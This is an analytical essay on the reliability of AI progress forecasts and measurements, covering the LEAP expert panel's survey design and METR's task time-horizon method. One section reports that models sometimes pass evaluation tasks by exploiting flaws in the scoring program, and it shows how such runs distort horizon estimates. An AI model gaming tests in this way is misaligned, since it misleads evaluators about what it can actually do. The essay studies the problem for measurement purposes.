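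In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. They also poll about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence services. Each survey has five or six questions, such as what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030. Panelists usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

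The institute wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it listed highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, think-tank researchers and similar figures. Of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists, 280 completed a survey, or about 7%. Others joined because an invitee had recommended them. (To avoid recruiting only like-minded friends, the institute asked for two people the invitee would mostly agree with and two they would mostly disagree with.)

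Murphy and colleagues also compared the traits of respondents and invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. People with these ties were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. That is well above the 1.5-fold differences between groups that AI Impacts found in its survey, and ties to effective altruism are much more closely related to opinions about AI than seniority is. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. LEAP takes far more time than the AI Impacts survey, so its selection may be stronger, but its figures show that participation rates can differ between groups by a factor of two or more.

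When the institute reweighted the answers to match the invitees on these and other traits, the overall results barely changed. Respondents with and without ties to effective altruism must therefore have made fairly similar forecasts. Reweighting can't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents within a group.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute ties rewards to accuracy, using a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability x. Under the simplest such rule, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the penalty to expect is

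q × (1 − x)² + (1 − q) × x²

This is smallest when x equals q, so moving the answer above or below q can only increase it. But the rule works only if someone can determine whether the event happened, and there is no agreed measure of whether AI progress has been "rapid". The institute chose to let the panel itself decide at the end of 2030.

Panelists read three scenarios for that date. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for the rapid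 scenario and 28% for the slow one.

The report of 10 November 2025 presented these figures as probabilities, with a 23% chance of a rapid world. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) quoted the exact question and, on 20 November, argued that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, predicting that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is different from giving him a 55% chance of winning. One of the report's authors had defended the presentation as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgement is used in place of a fact that nobody can look up. By 2 December the institute had changed the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

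To see how far apart the two readings can be, let q be the probability of a rapid world, a the share of panelists who would say "rapid" in such a world, and b the share who would say it in any other world. Then

expected share saying "rapid" = q × a + (1 − q) × b

A panelist might give a rapid world a 10% chance and expect 90% of colleagues to recognise it if it happens. If the panelist also expects 15% of them to say "rapid" in any other world, the expected share saying "rapid" is (10% × 90%) + (90% × 15%), or 22.5%. An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with a probability of about 10%, but also with many other probabilities.

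| Share saying "rapid" in a rapid world | Share saying "rapid" in any other world | Probability of a rapid world implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

A panelist can treat the two questions as the same only if they expect the whole panel to judge correctly. The report author who replied to Bouchard mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, which is a reason to expect disagreement. Also, only people still on the panel in 2030 will vote.

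We can't tell which question panelists had in mind either. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the report contained three versions of the question. The survey asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid", a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose it, and the main text gave the probability of rapid progress itself. The scenarios filled more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

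Even a panelist who read the question carefully had to know the scoring rule to choose the best answer. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the best answer for the panelist in the example is 22.5%, the average of the possible shares weighted by their probabilities. Under a rule based on absolute error, the best answer would be 15%, the share in the more likely world. A panelist who gave the probability of rapid progress instead would enter 10%. The published 23% probably averages several kinds of answer in unknown proportions, and the new wording doesn't make it possible to separate them.

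Ezra Karger of the institute replied that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism therefore does not greatly affect the results. titotal calls this a fair point and notes that the report had 18 questions, but says that few of the others were about AI progress in general and that readers were likely to quote this one. A December summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gives the figure as a 23% chance. titotal suggests asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking how they expect the panel to vote if it comes true. The first answer would give the panelist's belief, and the institute could score the second.

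Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes a good deal of progress, and respondents who saw it as the minimum may have raised their expectations. AI Impacts measured framing effects by giving random groups different wordings, but the panel's organisers used only one version of the question, so nobody can measure the effect here.

### A median date with a condition attached

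In April and May 2026 the institute asked LEAP about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This time the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expect this to happen, if it happens. The years are still forecasts of when the panel will agree, which could be some time after the technology arrives.

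The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median probability of 80% that AGI, under the definition used, will arrive before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The heading above these results gives the median forecast as AGI "by 2050", omitting the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

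For a single forecaster who holds the experts' median views, the overall chance of AGI by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The forecaster thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. This happens between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the chance rises linearly between those dates. If the forecaster had given AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, the overall chance would not reach 50% this century.

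But the published figures are medians across different people, and the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date. Two hypothetical panels of three forecasters each illustrate this.

| Panel and forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date, if it arrives | Year when overall chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, A | 100% | 2050 | 2050 |
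| First panel, B | 80% | 2035 | About 2040 |
| First panel, C | 40% | 2080 | Not before 2100 |
| Second panel, D | 100% | 2035 | 2035 |
| Second panel, E | 40% | 2050 | Not before 2100 |
| Second panel, F | 80% | 2080 | About 2085 |

Both panels would publish a median probability of 80% and a median conditional date of 2050, but the median of the last column is 2050 in the first panel and about 2085 in the second. Readers who have only the published medians cannot calculate the last column's median, because that requires the individual answers, which the institute has.

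A forecaster's overall date for AGI can't be earlier than their date conditional on AGI arriving, because allowing for the possibility that it never arrives can only delay the point at which the probability reaches 50%. The median overall date therefore can't be earlier than the median conditional date. The median conditional date among LEAP's experts is 2050, so their median overall date is 2050 or later.

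In the following wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked panelists to forecast many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. The answers help show how much of the risk panelists attribute to rapid progress, but they are hard to score because a forecast that assumes rapid progress can't be checked if progress turns out to be slow.

### Scoring only the questions that have resolved

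The forecasting website Metaculus has a large archive of old questions. Judging forecasters by all the questions that already have an answer can make good forecasters look bad, as Lehmann (2025) explains in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2036, a "yes" can settle it on any day until then, but a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. So before the deadline, most of the long-running questions that already have answers are ones where the event came early.

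Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about the next year and 100 about the next ten years. She gives each event a 30% chance, and 30 events in each group happen by their deadline. After two years, all the one-year questions have resolved, 30 as "yes" and 70 as "no". If the 30 events in the ten-year group are spread evenly over the decade, six of those questions have resolved as "yes" and the other 94 are still open.

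If an analyst scores every resolved question, 36 of 106, or 34%, ended in "yes", so the forecaster, who predicted 30%, seems to have underestimated the risks by four points. Counting the open questions as "no" produces a larger error, because 36 of 200 is only 18% and she then seems to have overestimated the risks by twelve points. Dropping the whole ten-year group, including the six questions that have already resolved, gives the right answer, which is that exactly 30% of the remaining 100 questions ended in "yes".

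Among Lehmann's real examples, the one with the longest wait is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 a large earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance below 10%. Counting this as a mistake now would be premature, because a fair score must also include the places where nothing has happened yet, and their forecasts run until 2038.

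To measure the effect, Lehmann first simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. This forecaster appeared to give probabilities that were too low until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then took 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, as they stood in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had a deadline after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which had resolved early because they captured it in 2021. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of "yes" by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts.

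A shift of 1.47 points is small, and its direction is predictable, because questions that resolve early in this way always resolve "yes". The shift would be larger in a collection with a larger share of long-dated questions, and forecasts of AI milestones often run for decades. A list of milestones that AI has already reached will include many that came sooner than people expected, even if the forecasts as a whole were sound.

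The remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed, and Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias. Where waiting is impractical, an analyst can assume that the risk is the same every year, which turns a 30% chance over ten years into about 3.5% a year. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that the years already past can be scored. He also warns that forecasters who care more about this year's score than about their score in 2040 have a reason to overstate the chance of early events, because those events would improve their score soon. No filter on the questions removes this incentive.

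### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

Late in 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

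Something similar happened in the spring 2026 wave. Experts forecast how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Lehmann's caution applies to both examples because neither deadline had passed. A record can rise but never fall, so a forecast of one can be proved too low at any time but too high only at the deadline. If half of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low and half too high, only the low ones could be identified as errors early in the year. The programming result does settle the programming question, since the best score for 2026 will be at least 33% whatever happens later, but it doesn't show how often the panel underestimates.

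The programming score is also a rough measure. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and a forecast of 14% means about two. At the time of the survey, the leading models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two to the three already solved. The panelists' forecast was still too low, but a miss of three problems on a short test is less dramatic than reaching the 2030 forecast within weeks.

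Stronger evidence comes from an older tournament, in which participants made their forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute published its assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025, about three years after the forecasts, so errors in both directions had had time to appear. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). These benchmarks aren't three independent tests, though, because better language models raised all of the scores together, and a forecaster who missed that one development would have been wrong on each.

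### From next year's score to a date decades away

LEAP asks both short-range and long-range questions, partly so that its organisers can find out whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions is related to their long-range forecasts. If the forecasters who did best on questions for 2026 also expect AGI sooner than the rest, that might be a reason to prefer their dates.

The early evidence on such a relation is discouraging. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and found that neither group systematically expected more AI progress. Among the panel's specialists, the superforecasters' conditional date for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts'. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters have similar views about the distant future, knowing who was accurate doesn't help anyone choose between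 those views.

A clear relation would still need careful interpretation, because in a year of fast progress, everyone who expects fast progress will do well on most AI questions, whether that expectation comes from insight or temperament. A hundred such questions might therefore provide little more evidence than one. The institute could reduce this problem by scoring questions from several years, including years of slow progress, and questions on which optimism about AI doesn't favor any answer.

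Even then, we have to assume that skill at predicting next year's benchmarks carries over to predicting 2050. Short-range scores can't show whether it does, just as survey replies can't show how nonrespondents would have answered. Only long-range questions that have reached their deadlines could show this, and LEAP, which began in 2025, doesn't have any yet.

The panel's forecasts might also be wrong as a group, in which case the best evidence is the benchmark results themselves. How much these results should change a long-range forecast depends on how likely they were with and without early AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, as in the table above, and then learns that benchmark scores have risen much faster than expected. If she thinks such a rise had an 80% chance if AGI arrives by 2039 and a 60% chance if it doesn't, she should raise her forecast to 25%. If the second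 figure were 20% instead of 60%, she should raise it to 50%.

Which of these is reasonable depends on why she expected a late date. Some people expect one because they think AI will be slow to master hard problems, and a jump in programming scores is strong evidence against that view. Others expect high test scores soon but think that unreliability, a lack of physical experience or the habits of employers will hold AI back for decades. The jump gives them little reason to revise, because they would have predicted it or at least not ruled it out. The institute could use its experts' written explanations, which ran to more than 460,000 words in the first three surveys, to tell these groups apart.

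The panelists revised their views only a little. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Panelists who left between the two surveys may have revised differently. Most panelists seem to have treated nine months of better-than-expected benchmark results as modest evidence about 2040. The results so far don't show whether they are right or are making the same mistake as in their benchmark forecasts.

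## METR's time horizon: models that outrun the longest tasks

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. Its chart of ratings for models since 2019 is among the most cited evidence that AI is improving quickly. LEAP asks its panelists to forecast future values. The ratings come from a fixed set of test tasks. By early 2026 the best models could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR could no longer tell how much more they could do.

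A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that METR estimates the model can complete half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works on its own for two hours, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From test results to a horizon

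METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. None takes people longer than 30 hours.

To set each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, discards failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product). If it has no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

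An AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

logit(p) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that the model passes a task, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p). When a task is as long as the horizon, the right side is zero and the odds are even. If b is 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds by 0.55, so the model passes 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 65% of tasks half as long. METR's software searches for the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

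The same curve gives a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so its fitted curve is flatter, with a slope near 0.4.

A model that completes tasks "half the time" could always pass half of them, or pass each one half the time. METR finds something in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a model's attempts at a task all have the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at the same task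 therefore add little information, and forty attempts at five tasks are closer to five independent results than to forty.

### What five long tasks can show

Suppose a suite has five tasks that take a person 16 hours, and nothing longer. If the slope is 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon passes such a task 69% of the time, and one with a 160-hour horizon passes it 88% of the time. A new model attempts each task once and passes four. The chance of exactly four passes is

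5 × p⁴ × (1 − p)

which is 0.35 for the 40-hour horizon and 0.36 for the 160-hour horizon. A fourfold difference in ability makes almost no difference to the probability of the result.

| Horizon | Chance of passing one 16-hour task | Chance of passing four of five | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 23% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 8 hours | 35% | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
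| 40 hours | 69% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 80 hours | 80% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 160 hours | 88% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 640 hours | 96% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Passing four of the five tasks is strong evidence against a short horizon, since that result is about 33 times as likely with a 160-hour horizon as with a 4-hour one. It is weak evidence about anything above 40 hours. If the model passes all five, a longer horizon always makes the result more likely, so the tasks put no upper limit on the horizon. The horizon is then censored, like the finishing time of a runner who is still on the course when the clock stops.

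Adding more 16-hour tasks would only partly solve this. With enough of them, METR could establish that a model passes 88% of them, but it would still need the slope to calculate a horizon. With a slope of 1 the horizon would be 64 hours, with 0.6 it would be 160, and with 0.4 about 500. METR has to estimate the slope from shorter tasks, and nothing in the suite can confirm that it stays the same beyond the longest one. Longer tasks would be more useful. If the model attempted five 160-hour tasks and passed four, the result would favour the 160-hour horizon over the 40-hour one by 14 to 1.

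### The published values

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data, recalculates the horizon each time, and records how much the horizon varies. The first five rows of the table are from January 2026, before METR corrected an error in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), where Lee read it off METR's chart.

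| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

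The lower end of each interval is roughly half the estimate, even for Claude Opus 4.6, but the upper end rises further above the estimate as models approach the top of the suite. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Within a month of that change, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

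These intervals leave out some sources of error, including the choice of curve. That choice matters most near the top of the suite, where few results constrain the fit. In March 2026, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones.

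This odd result comes from how heavily the fit penalizes unexpected failures. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Failing a task that the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success adds ten times the penalty of failing one with a 50% chance. The software reduces that penalty by flattening the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen the estimated horizon by hours. A suite with many tasks of several days would prevent this, because failures on those tasks would keep the curve low at that length. METR's earlier fitting error made strong models' horizons too long in the same way, because its software penalized steep slopes and so drew the curves too flat.

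METR also tried fitting other curves, some of which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding tasks with publicly available text had a bigger effect on Claude Opus 4.6, reducing its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks, because a handful of machine learning problems account for almost all of the drop. All these alternative estimates lie between 5 and 66 hours. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of at least five hours on this kind of task, but the 12-hour estimate could easily be too high by half or too low by several times.

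In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current suite. It gave the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". This bound does not show that the model's horizon is longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval extends to 66 hours. To rank the two, an analyst would have to compare their results task by task.

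### Runs that break the rules

A model can also pass a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's staff look for such runs and can change their scores. When there are many such runs, how they are counted can matter more than anything else in the analysis.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It passes four without cheating, fails two, and cheats on the other four. If METR estimates the horizon from only these attempts, with a slope of 0.6, the result depends on how it counts the cheating.

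| Treatment of the four dishonest runs | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 67% | 36 hours |
| Count them as passes | 80% | 79 hours |

Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the honest results are missing not at random and the 36-hour estimate is too high. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of these tasks honestly. This gives a cautious lower figure for what the model can do, and a fair figure for how often it did what it was asked. In June 2026, METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted such runs, and said that the results were not robust.

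The models on METR's chart are also a selected sample. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend. A copy of the page from August 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a value. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity to test models. But an estimate is also harder to defend when a model is too strong for the task suite, so the missing models may include some with the longest horizons.

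### How fast the horizon doubles

Forecasters often care more about the *doubling time*, how long the best models' horizon takes to double, than about the horizon itself. For two models, it is the number of months between their releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. The doubling time is easier to measure than the horizon because some errors cancel. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the ratios between horizons, and therefore the doubling time, would not change.

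An error in one model's horizon still affects the estimated doubling time, but the effect is smaller when the models compared were released further apart. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 35 months apart, with estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes and 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time is 5.5 months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time is 3.5 months. A thirteenfold range in the horizon therefore changes the doubling time by two months.

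The same uncertainty is much more serious over a single year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out twelve months before Claude Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about an hour. The doubling time between them is 3.3 months if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, but it ranges from 2.0 to 5.2 months across the interval for that horizon. Lee makes this point about the apparent speed-up in early 2026, which he thinks could be real or a statistical artefact.

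The evidence for an earlier speed-up is better. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the tasks used, and the older suite of 170 tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR thinks its new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The doubling time gets shorter in both suites, but they share most of their tasks, so the two results aren't independent.

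The bound for Claude Mythos Preview also puts an upper limit on the average doubling time, but no lower limit. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours takes at least 8.1 doublings. These happened in about three years, so the average doubling time was at most about four and a half months. The bound can't show whether progress had recently sped up or slowed down. An analyst who treated it as exactly 16 hours could see a slowdown that didn't happen. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach 24 hours in June and 48 in October, but a chart capped at 16 hours would show it rising to 16 and then staying flat.

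Could progress really be slowing? The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like steady exponential growth, so the points on METR's chart are also compatible with a curve that levels off later. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling is behind it:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

If the doubling time started at four months and the horizon's ceiling is 20 hours, the doubling time would have risen to ten months when the horizon reached 12 hours, and METR would probably have noticed. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the doubling time would have risen only to four and a half months by then, and the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish that from steady growth.

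METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity to early data is a good reason not to believe any particular ceiling. The absence of a slowdown is evidence against a ceiling near the length of the suite's longest tasks, since growth would already have slowed. It is very weak evidence against a ceiling of several hundred hours, because METR's data would look almost the same with or without one.

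### The people who timed the tasks

All these calculations treat a task's length as known, but METR estimates it from the attempts of a few people. The estimate depends on how METR picks those people and which of their attempts it keeps.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collects about four attempts per task, and it uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable times. Measured times are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for evaluating the strongest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

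Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 4 and 6 hours, and two give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours, but the two who gave up would each have needed more than 10 hours. If both had finished at exactly 10 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 7 hours, so the true figure is higher than that. Since models get credit for the recorded length, their horizons come out too short.

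In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

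Other errors make horizons too long. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Suppose many tasks take 8 hours, but errors of this size lead METR to record a few at 24. A model will pass those few as easily as the rest, so the fitted curve will overstate its success rate on 24-hour tasks. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be overestimates, so this error is worst for the strongest models.

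METR tried to remove the effect of errors in its task lengths with a method called SIMEX. It added more random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, it recorded every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain all of the long horizons.

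Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers", and that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR describes the people it pays to do the tasks as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have never seen the tasks before, so METR thinks they take longer than someone doing similar work in a familiar job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

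Witkin's objection is a strong one against reading 12 hours as a day and a half of an ordinary programmer's work. It is weaker against the growth rate, because the doubling time wouldn't change if the group were too fast or too slow by the same factor on every task. It would change if the group's speed relative to other people varied with task length. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, it underestimated the lengths of those tasks most. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility, says that the available data can't test it, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR recorded the longest tasks at half the time its usual participants would need, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 24 hours instead of 12, GPT-4's would stay the same, and the doubling time between them would fall from 4.6 months to 4.0.

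### When a tenfold increase is a small step

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, equal ratios between horizons might not mean equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models using item-response theory, a set of methods developed for school and psychological tests. These methods estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between a task's length and its difficulty to curve to fit the data.

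The relation between task length and difficulty for AI is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

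As an extreme case, suppose all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally difficult. A model that passed 49% of them would have a horizon of about 2 minutes, while one that passed 51% would have a horizon of about 30 minutes. METR's chart would show nearly four doublings for a gain of two percentage points.

METR's straight-line fit can't bend in this way, so its figures for weaker models are wrong as horizons. For some models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals, and their curves predict results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's do. But when they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's. The chart is therefore fairly reliable for following how AI ability grows over time, but not for learning how long a task GPT-4 could do. Nguyen and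 Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, which doesn't depend on either model because neither uses release dates.

Forecasters also cannot assume that the straight-line relation between task length and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. Tasks of 300 hours might be mostly more of the same work, and little harder for an AI that can already manage 30, so that a small improvement would make horizons rise sharply. Or they might require skills that no shorter task does, and horizons would stall while the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a straight-line fit would not detect either pattern, and suggest publishing the relation between length and difficulty alongside any horizon based on longer tasks.

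### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR released results from a task suite with a higher ceiling in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended tasks that require judgment. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

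With longer tasks, METR can again test strong models on tasks they will probably fail, which addresses the problem that limited its estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to a lower bound. If horizons kept growing exponentially past the limit of the old tasks, that would also rule out the S-shaped curves that level off lowest, though curves that level off higher would remain possible.

But adding longer tasks makes human completion times harder to collect. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of expert work, and more if some attempts failed. The alternative is to estimate the times, but METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that people had also completed under timed conditions, and very few of those were long. Estimates for tasks that take several weeks may not be as accurate. An error of a factor of four would equal two doublings,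 or about eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

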